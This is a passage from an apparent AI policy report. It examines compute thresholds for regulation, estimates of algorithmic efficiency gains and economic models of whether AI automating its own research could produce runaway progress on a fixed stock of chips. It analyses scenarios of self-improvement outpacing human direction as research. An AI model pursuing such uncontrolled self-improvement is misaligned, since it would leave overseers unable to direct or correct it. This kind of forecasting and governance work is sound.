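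Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, predicted trouble of this kind in her 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that fixed thresholds are shortsighted because "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, a far larger open model. By C = 6ND, the smaller model used about a fifth of the compute. She also pointed out that the FLOP count leaves out techniques applied after training that change what a model can do, such as prompting it to reason step by step or letting it look things up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training run.

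People who defend compute thresholds mostly accept these facts. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler call the thresholds one tool among many. They think it is misguided to argue over whether capability thresholds would be better than compute thresholds, since regulators can use both. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes a way to combine them, in which developers would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for dangerous abilities, and governments would restrict only the models that failed.

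The main advantage of using compute as a filter is that it is cheap. Evaluating a model for help with bioweapons or cyberattacks is slow and expensive, and requiring it of every model would ruin small companies while finding almost nothing. Alternatives such as the number of users or the harm already done are known only after release, but a developer can estimate compute before training begins, and regulators can check it afterwards. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) agrees with Hooker that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, and that rules about which models a company may release would need something better. But it argues that if a rule only requires registration, a mistake means that some companies fill in forms unnecessarily.

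This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but it does less about the dangerous models they miss, since nobody tests a model that falls below the threshold. Transformer's case depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in the models with the most compute. Its example was a threshold above GPT-4 and below the compute that people then expected for GPT-5. GPT-5 used far less than that, and a threshold in the upper part of that range would have missed it. The article anticipated that reasoning models might cause problems, and suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning and perhaps inference, or covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. The last option would catch GPT-5, but somebody would have to test a model to find out how well it performs, and the threshold was supposed to avoid that expense.

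Transformer also argued that secret training was very unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government. That holds for the largest runs, but the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier worked example could train DeepSeek-R1-0528 on text in about 21 hours.

A compute threshold becomes harder to set over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Epoch AI expects over 200 models above 10^26 by the start of 2030, compared with one in February 2025. To keep regulatory costs low and catch only the leading models, governments have to keep raising the threshold. But better algorithms and distillation give smaller models last year's abilities, and governments would have to lower the threshold to catch them. Heim and Koessler see promise in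 counting effective compute instead, which would adjust for better methods, but regulators would then have to measure how good each developer's methods are.

A training compute threshold is most useful when a dangerous ability first appears in a general-purpose model and only a few large companies could have built it. Even then, the threshold is better for identifying the company than the model. OpenAI would have stood out in 2025 by its research budget, whichever of its models had the larger training run, and inspectors already at the company could have tested GPT-5 as well as GPT-4.5. Counting training compute gives almost no protection once the ability has spread to models trained with 10^24 FLOP, or if it comes from a biological model of that size.

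These tests support a weaker form of the claim that compute predicts dangerous capability. With the same data and methods, more compute reliably lowers a model's error and usually makes it more capable. Researchers can estimate the size of that improvement before training, though less accurately the further they extrapolate. They cannot use the FLOP count to predict which new skills a model will gain, or to rank models built by different companies in different years. The record also doesn't establish a level of compute below which models are known to be safe. The smallest amount of compute that could produce a dangerous model depends on the data, the methods and the person using the model, and developers are still finding ways to reduce it.

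## How much progress came from compute and how much from algorithms

Whoever has the most chips will stay ahead for years unless developers quickly reduce the compute needed for a given ability, in which case small groups will soon be able to produce what takes a giant data centre today. Researchers first used records of past models to estimate how quickly this compute requirement falls, and have since begun to test the rate by experiment.

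### An estimate from 231 models

Most later work starts from a figure by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose size, amount of training data and loss on a standard collection of text they could find. They then fitted a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law in which parameters and data count for more every year:

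Effective parameters = N × e^(g × years)

Effective data = D × e^(h × years)

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and g and h are the rates at which developers get better at using each. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h even if physical compute stays the same. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, and in their preferred version, g + h is about 0.99 a year.

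- Time for the required compute to halve: 0.693 ÷ 0.99 = 0.70 years, or 8.4 months
- Saving after one year: e^0.99 = about 2.7-fold, which later writers round to 3
- Saving after ten years: e^9.9 = about 20,000-fold

Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Their 95% interval for the time it takes this compute requirement to halve is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which over ten years means a saving of anywhere from 300-fold to 100 million-fold. They call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation and point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

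Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, which accounts for 6 of the 10.3 orders of magnitude by which effective compute grew, or 58%. The researchers also calculated how much each factor had lowered the loss, and attributed 60% to 95% of the reduction to larger models and datasets. The share from algorithms shrank over time, from 41% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM (the standard design for language models before the transformer) to 7% of the improvement between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

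Ho and colleagues warn that bigger training runs and better algorithms tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Whitfill (2025) identifies a deeper problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, but the formula assumes that everyone's algorithms are equally good in any given year.

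Suppose the best developers can succeed with modest datasets while weaker rivals need huge ones. The models trained on the most data will not look much better than the rest, so the fit will underestimate the effect of data and attribute too much of the improvement over the years to algorithms. If the best developers also have the largest datasets, the fit will attribute to data some of the improvement that came from algorithms. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of algorithmic progress of 45% a year. The method estimated 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

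Whitfill's one piece of evidence for the first case is a gap between two estimates of the exponent for data, which is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so it could be nine times too high. A correction that large would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold for the whole decade, which is hard to believe because controlled experiments have found bigger savings from replacing one design with another. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and says the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Still, a co-author of the 2024 paper, writing in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

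### Taking a transformer apart

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides how much compute each algorithm gets. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) built a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced its parts one at a time with alternatives, mostly older ones, and measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

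| Modern part | Alternative | Compute saved by the modern part |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network) before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters that gives each its own step size | Plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of where each token stands in the text | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
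| SwiGLU, a function the network applies to its signals | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| RMSNorm, a simpler formula for normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09-fold |
| Newer schedules for how fast the model learns | The original transformer's schedule | Under 1.05-fold |

Each of these changes cuts the compute needed by less than half, and their savings overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the complete modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. Multiplying the separate savings from these changes and from the switch from the LSTM to the first transformers would give 21.7 times less. The overlap was also large among changes to the transformer itself. Four changes that developers have made since 2017 together reduced compute 1.33-fold, while multiplying their separate savings would give 3.55-fold.

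They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. That test would overstate the progress in engines, just as removing one part from a modern network would overstate the progress in that part.

Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so for these they used other researchers' estimates. Mixture-of-experts designs, in which the network uses only some of its parameters for each token, might give a twofold saving, better data a threefold saving, and better ways of dividing text into tokens about a 1.6-fold saving. Even with these included, they could account for only a 76-fold gain in small models. The historical estimate of 22,000-fold is about 290 times larger.

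### Gains that grow with scale

Most of the missing factor seems to come from the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, then fitted a curve to each family. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the transformers' error above the floor by about 19% and the LSTMs' by about 14%. This difference compounds, so the LSTM needs a growing multiple of the transformer's compute to match it. That multiple is 7.9 at a loss of 5.3. On the fitted curves, it is 29 at a loss of 4.4 and about 77 at the compute levels of 2017.

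The second gain that grows with scale comes from how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the model and its training data should grow together. The two recipes give similar results over the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but diverge beyond it. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the published formulas without training any models, and assumed that developers followed the first recipe and then switched to the second.

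To compare their results with the historical estimate, they extrapolated both gains to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. They take this as the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, although GPT-4 used over a thousand times more.

- From the LSTM to the transformer: 352-fold
- From Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's: 3.7-fold
- Everything else, including mixture-of-experts: 2.6-fold
- Total: 352 × 3.7 × 2.6 = about 3,400-fold (3,360 before rounding)
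- Share of the first two: log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) = 88%

The share uses logarithms because the gains multiply, so a tenfold saving should count the same whether it comes first or last.

At a budget of 10^16 FLOP, the same inventions might reduce the compute needed by only about 20-fold. A developer who stayed at that budget throughout the decade would have gained much less from better algorithms than one who trained ever larger models. The transformer dates from 2017, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing as training runs got larger. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes a fixed yearly improvement in algorithms, so under it that growing advantage would look like a steady supply of new ideas. In this sense, compute drove much of what researchers had counted as algorithmic progress.

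Gundlach and colleagues show how much estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the model used for comparison. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) quantifies the difference using an earlier version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers whose compute grew with the industry's, but only 155-fold at a fixed 10^18 FLOP. The compute required to reach a given level of performance halved about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, so a developer who had already switched would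 have seen much slower progress.

These results support the speed claim, since they suggest that algorithmic progress would slow down if compute stopped growing. They also suggest that researchers need large runs to recognise a good idea. An invention that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 in a small test might cut it by a factor of 100 in a large run, and researchers who can run only small tests may discard it. Forethought adds that a late discovery could have a bigger effect than an early one, because more compute would be available by then. That makes a compute overhang more dangerous than it would be if the saving were the same at every scale.

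But the same results count against the capability claim, which holds that the choice of algorithm matters little next to scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the choice between an LSTM and a transformer matters more as scale increases. By 2023, a developer still using LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times as much compute to match transformers. Developers gained so much from a millionfold increase in compute partly because they had found an architecture that could make use of it.

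The extrapolation is the weakest part of the case. By the formula C = 6ND, the largest transformer in the scaling experiments took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the curves have to hold over a further 65,000-fold increase in compute to reach the 2023 budget. Suppose the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% wider or narrower. If the curves stay fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where there are measurements, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 36,000-fold. If they don't, it could range from 17-fold to two million-fold. The two innovations still account for most of the gain in these variations, so their share is more certain than the total.

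The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. However, the 88% figure may be too low. Forethought cites two papers on the compute saving from mixture-of-experts designs. One estimates it at sevenfold with 10^22 FLOP, and the other at twentyfold with 10^20. Both find that the saving grows with compute, while Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant twofold.

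Even the full reconstruction is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 figure. The real gap is wider, because Gundlach and colleagues' total covers 2012 to 2023, while the 22,000 figure starts only in 2014.

### How much of it was better data

Better data may explain part of the gap. Ho and colleagues' method counts cleaner or more useful training text as algorithmic progress, because such text lets a developer reach the same loss with fewer tokens. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that this makes "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for the progress that compute doesn't explain.

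*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) measured the gains from better data and better model designs separately. Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of published designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and six years of better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Combining the newest design with the newest data reduced it about 15-fold compared with the oldest pair, or 1.57-fold a year. This is less than the 44-fold reduction that multiplying the separate gains would give, and the transformer experiments showed the same pattern.

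Their runs were also small, and data quality may matter less in large models, which have enough capacity to absorb a lot of poor text without much harm. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering stops helping once there is enough compute. Patel and Han also doubt that efficiency is the right measure of the work on models. Much of that work kept very large training runs from breaking down, which doesn't show up as an efficiency gain in tests at 10^19 FLOP.

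Some gains from data depend on compute already used to train another model. In distillation, for example, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute, not counting the teacher's own training. A small company that trains on synthetic text from a larger model also benefits from the compute used to train that model.

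Epoch AI points out that models improved over a recent year in which training compute hardly grew. If most efficiency gains came from applying old inventions at larger scales, progress should have slowed. Better data is a more natural explanation, and so is reinforcement learning, which neither set of experiments covers.

### Why the yearly rates differ so much

Estimates of the yearly saving from better algorithms now range from under 2-fold to 60-fold, with several close to 3-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of these: Ho and colleagues' estimate, a guess of about 4-fold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a 3-fold estimate based on the prices of open models after allowing for cheaper chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that the fall in the cost of running models, adjusted for hardware, roughly matches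 the fall in training compute. This agreement is encouraging, but prices and training compute are different measures, and Amodei's figure is a guess.

The 6-fold estimate comes from benchmarks instead of loss on text. No single benchmark stays useful for comparing old and new models, because new models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They put each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, where a model should score about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65, a difference about as large as a normal year's progress among the leading models.

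Epoch AI uses this scale to estimate how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. Its main estimate is a 6-fold reduction per year, with a range of 2 to 50 across families of models. Two other methods in the same work give 10-fold and 20-fold reductions. Unlike the 2024 estimate, these figures include some of the gains from post-training.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI fitted a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with less training compute than any earlier model. On that line, the required compute falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

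The higher rates measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. A developer trying to match a model knows that it can be done, can often distil from that model or a similar one, and can choose training data to suit the benchmarks. A developer at the frontier has none of these advantages. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it does not show how to surpass the best teacher model. The higher rates therefore describe how fast abilities spread, and multiplying the largest training run by 16 or 60 each year is not a sound way to predict the next frontier model.

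A trend fitted to only a few models can also be badly wrong. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving repeated every month, it would reach 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. In the forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter thought the estimate was too high, partly because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests or to have seen the questions. Newer models also tend to use more inference compute, which a count of training FLOP leaves out.

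| Source | Yearly saving | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.6-fold | Experiments with public designs and data, up to 10^19 FLOP |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 budgets, compared with LSTMs |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | About 3-fold | Compute for the same loss on text, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | Compute for the same capability across many benchmarks |
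| Epoch AI's overall guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) | All training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Compute to catch up with an existing capability, 2023 to 2025 |

Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt its own guess. At 10-fold a year, algorithmic progress would have cut the compute needed a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Better data and gains that grow with scale could explain some of this, but the author is not sure they are enough to account for a reduction that large.

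### What each rate would mean in five years

Suppose a dangerous ability appears today in a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. The compute needed for the same ability in five years is 10^26 FLOP divided five times by the factor by which the requirement falls each year. If it falls 3-fold a year, for example, the result is 10^26 ÷ 3^5, or about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The last column gives one way to supply the compute, at the 40% utilisation of the earlier worked run.

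| Yearly saving | Saving over five years | FLOP needed | Hardware that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 41 | 2 × 10^24 | 1,000 H100s for 71 days |
| 3-fold | 243 | 4 × 10^23 | 1,000 H100s for 12 days |
| 6-fold | 7,776 | 10^22 | 8 H100s for 47 days |
| 16-fold | 1 million | 10^20 | One H100 for three days |
| 60-fold | 800 million | 10^17 | One H100 for five minutes |

If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, compute would remain a serious obstacle for most of the five years. By the end, many companies and universities could train the model, but they would still need a cluster that a government could find or a cloud provider that could report them. If physical compute also kept growing fivefold a year, it would supply 59% of the growth in effective compute at the frontier. Treating compute as the main variable would then be a fair approximation.

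At a 6-fold rate, the same ability would require a single eight-chip server running for less than seven weeks. Governments cannot inspect every machine of that size. Restrictions on chips could then determine who gets the ability first and could delay its spread by perhaps three years, which is how long a 6-fold rate would take to reach the level that a 3-fold rate reaches in five. After that, safety would depend on defences that work even when many people have the ability.

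At 16-fold a year, that delay would shrink to two years, and by the fifth year anyone able to rent one chip for a weekend could train the model. The lever claim would then fail for any danger that comes from a fixed level of ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen. It might survive for dangers that come from being ahead of everyone else, because the owners of the biggest data centres could use the same discoveries as everyone else and still train better models and run more copies of them.

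The higher rates probably could not last that long. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^20 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 900 million parameters on 18 billion tokens. That model would have to match one of today's leading models while being less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. At the 60-fold rate, the model would have to do so while being no bigger than the ones Gundlach and colleagues trained in their experiments. The 3-fold rate would require a much less extreme improvement, since its 4 × 10^23 FLOP is somewhat below what Chinchilla used in 2022.

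Gains that grow with scale are another reason for caution, because they shrink when a developer cuts the size of a run. If the 13-month halving time that Forethought gives for a fixed budget applied here, five years of progress would reduce the compute needed for the ability only about 25-fold, to 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Ho and colleagues likewise say their results offer no compelling evidence that modern methods can make extremely small models match much larger ones. Forethought concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would remain effective for longer than a steady 3-fold rate implies.

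Distillation and better data could still make catching up much faster than that. But distillation requires a stronger model, and if nobody had trained one, the small developer would have to develop the ability some other way. The fastest rates in the table come from years when a few companies kept training larger models that others could copy, so those rates may not predict how quickly small developers would progress if those companies stopped.

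## Economic models of runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips

If AI systems take over the research that makes AI more efficient, each gain in efficiency will let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can look for the next gain. Economists have modeled what would happen if AI did all AI research and nobody added more chips. Progress might accelerate until years of it fit into months, or it might stall because a growing number of AI researchers had to share the same chips for their experiments. If it would stall, governments could prevent runaway progress by limiting the number of chips, but otherwise a limit could only slow it down.

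### The feedback loop

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes three ways AI could speed up its own development: writing better software, designing better chips, and building more chips with the help of robots. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a developer can use better software almost immediately, so many models cover only software.

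Suppose a developer's chips can run a million AI researchers, who find a way to run the same model with half the compute. The same chips can now run two million. If they find the next halving sooner than the first, the workforce grows faster and faster. If the next halving takes longer because they have already found the easy improvements, progress continues but slows down.

The researchers also need chips to test their ideas. They can't tell by reasoning alone whether a new way of normalising a network's signals will help, so they train models with and without it. With a fixed stock of chips, every doubling of the workforce halves the experiment compute per researcher. After ten doublings, each researcher would have about a thousandth of the original amount. How much this matters depends on whether good researchers can make do with fewer experiments.

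### The loop without a compute limit

The simplest models ignore experiments. Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists developed to study innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of the software. One way to measure it is by how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A improves.
- E is the amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda) shows how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work.
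- β (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. Better software slows growth by using up the easy ideas, while more labour speeds it up. Once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. It fades if r is below 1.

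Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who studied the history of three subfields of AI research and measured labour by counting the authors of published papers. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are much wider, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with progress that fades. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and calculate how long it would take for progress to become ten times faster:

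- Averages: λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β = 0.39
- Effect of one doubling of A: the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39 = 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long
- Doublings needed for a tenfold pace: log2(10) ÷ 0.39 = about 8.5, which they round up to 9
- Length of the first doubling, at the recent pace of software progress: 4.5 months
- Total time: 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) = about 17 months

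At the end of those 17 months, developers would make as much progress in about five weeks as they now make in a year. The result is sensitive to r. The table holds β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 123% | Never |
| 1 | 100% | Never |
| 1.2 | 87% | 31 months |
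| 1.39 (the average used above) | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 53% | 9 months |

The length of the first doubling matters just as much. A doubling every 4.5 months matches the sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated from benchmarks, in years when compute was growing fast. If algorithms improve only threefold a year, the 17 months becomes 29. Forethought put the doubling time at about 13 months for developers on a fixed budget, which would stretch the 17 months to just over four years. Since this loop is supposed to run on a fixed stock of chips, the slowest of these rates may be the fairest to use.

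However, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump in labour when AI takes over from human researchers. A company might go from thousands of researchers to the equivalent of 20 million. With λ at 1.40, the equation implies that a thousandfold jump in labour would make progress about 16,000 times faster, and the software would double in quality every 12 minutes. Nobody could train and test a new version in that time, so the equation cannot hold for so large a jump.

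A λ of 1.40 is also suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although larger teams usually duplicate more work. A plausible explanation is that compute was growing rapidly in the same years, and some of the progress attributed to researchers came from that growth. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make the estimates of r too high. They add that the estimates could also be too low, because most leave out gains from post-training and from better tools for models, and count a more capable researcher only as a larger number of ordinary ones.

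The number of chips matters even in this model, because it determines how many AI researchers a developer can run. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) includes the number of chips in the equation and finds that the speed of progress is proportional to that number raised to the power λ. With λ at 1.40, a developer with half the chips would progress 2.6 times more slowly, taking 45 months instead of 17. A smaller stock of chips would delay the explosion but would not change whether one happened.

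### What happens when experiments need chips

The calculation of 17 months leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. Tom Davidson, who co-authored the calculation, describes the need for this compute as one of the strongest objections to a software-driven intelligence explosion in his research note for the research group Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

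Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add experiment compute to the model. They replace labour with a measure of research effort, F, that combines compute and labour:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

- K is the compute available for research.
- L is research labour, human and AI together.
- γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, and 1 − γ is the weight on labour.
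- φ (phi) is the same as 1 − β in the earlier equation. The lower it is, the faster ideas get harder to find.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which shows how easily labour can replace compute.

If σ is zero, adding labour does not help without spare compute, just as hiring more drivers does not help a taxi company that has no spare taxis. If σ is high, a company can make up for scarce compute with more labour, or for scarce labour with more compute. An elasticity of exactly 1 is the boundary between the two kinds of case and has its own formula, K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

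The table shows how much F rises when labour increases but compute stays the same, if the two start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 330-fold | No ceiling |

Whitfill and Wu derive a different condition for an explosion in each range:

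- If σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ > 1. Extra labour soon stops helping, so ideas would have to get easier to find as the software improved.
- If σ is exactly 1, it requires φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. Labour always helps, but only in proportion to its weight.
- If σ is above 1, it requires φ + λ > 1, which is the same as r > 1 in the simpler model.

They consider φ > 1 fairly implausible, because it would make progress explode even with a constant number of human researchers. An elasticity below 1 therefore nearly rules out an explosion on fixed chips.

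Ho and Whitfill's averages imply a φ of −0.01. If σ is above 1, φ + λ comes to 1.39 and progress explodes. If σ is exactly 1, labour needs a weight of more than 72% for that to happen. In a company that spends efficiently, labour's weight equals its share of spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With a weight of one third, φ plus the weighted λ is only 0.46 and progress fades. This is only an illustration, since Ho and Whitfill did not count compute when they estimated λ and β. But it suggests that σ might have to be well above zero, and perhaps above 1, for the 17-month calculation to mean much.

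### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how AI companies responded as chips got cheaper relative to researchers. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads companies to use 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2.

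Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. The estimate fell to −0.10 in a second version, which replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. The model does not allow an elasticity below zero, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The first estimate remains above 1 and the second below 1 even with the larger of the two margins of error that Whitfill and Wu report.

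Over the period studied, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute and a shrinking share on staff. If researchers simply need FLOP, this looks like substitution, because the price of a FLOP fell and companies switched to the cheaper input. But if a FLOP became ten times cheaper while the largest training runs grew a thousandfold, a full-size experiment would cost a hundred times as much as before. If companies spent a larger share of their budgets on such experiments even as the price rose, they probably could not do without them.

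The dispute therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow with frontier training runs. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, a fixed stock of chips supports plenty of experiments, and extra researchers can help choose the best ones. If they need tests near the size of the frontier run, a company can run only a few at a time, however many researchers it has. More efficient algorithms would not automatically help, because a developer that can train its test models with less compute can also train a better model in its largest run, and the test models would have to improve to match.

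Whitfill and Wu's data are not good enough to show which of these possibilities is correct. Their staff counts include people who do no research, and many of their wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. The most serious gap is in research compute. They had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. According to Epoch AI's later figures, OpenAI's final training runs took only 9.6% of its research compute spending that year. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout, the elasticity would not be affected, but it would be if the true ratio changed over time.

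The assumption especially weakens the estimate of −0.10. It means that every company could run the same number of full-size experiments in every year, so the data contain no variation in the input this version is meant to test. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation fits 98% of the variation. The estimate of 2.58 rests on better data. But Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and the result changed completely.

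### Ways round the bottleneck

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson and Daniel Eth, argues that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns to research. The later paper by Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and Eth, lists four ways AI researchers might work around a shortage of compute. They could get better at predicting from small experiments what will work in large ones, use better software to run each experiment with less compute, move to kinds of research that need less compute, or find some improvements without experiments.

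Better prediction of large-scale results from small experiments would help most if experiments do have to grow with frontier training runs. A company with enough research compute for three full-size experiments could instead run 3,000 at a thousandth of the size, if the smaller ones were reliable. Whitfill and Wu include this benefit in their model but treat it as fixed. If AI researchers learned to get the same results from experiments a millionth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many again without any new chips.

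Small experiments can predict some results of large training runs. Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. predicted the loss of large models from much smaller ones. But results from Gundlach et al. suggest that a small test could miss an invention that helps mainly in large runs.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem, in which capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips. But they also suggest that developers may have found so many algorithms suited to large training runs because they kept doing larger runs. If they stopped getting more chips, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more from small runs, as university laboratories already do.

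Another reply is that an elasticity below 1 limits what extra labour can achieve, but the limit may be very high. With equal weights on compute and labour, unlimited labour would multiply research effort by 2 if the elasticity were 0.5, by 16 if it were 0.8, and by 512 if it were 0.9. Progress would eventually fade in all three cases, but a 512-fold increase could first compress decades of research into weeks.

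No one knows how close developers already are to the ceiling that a fixed stock of chips puts on progress. Suppose a company had OpenAI's chips but only one researcher, who worked very slowly. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, an economist there could argue that a huge workforce would make little difference, because it would soon run out of compute. Yet OpenAI obviously gets more out of those chips than one slow researcher could. The economist would be right that compute sets a ceiling, as it would at OpenAI, but would badly underestimate how much room the company had left.

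An elasticity below 1 would rule out an explosion that continues indefinitely, but not a burst of progress too fast for people to direct. An elasticity close to zero would rule out both, unless AI found a way to get more from each experiment.

### Research takes time as well as chips

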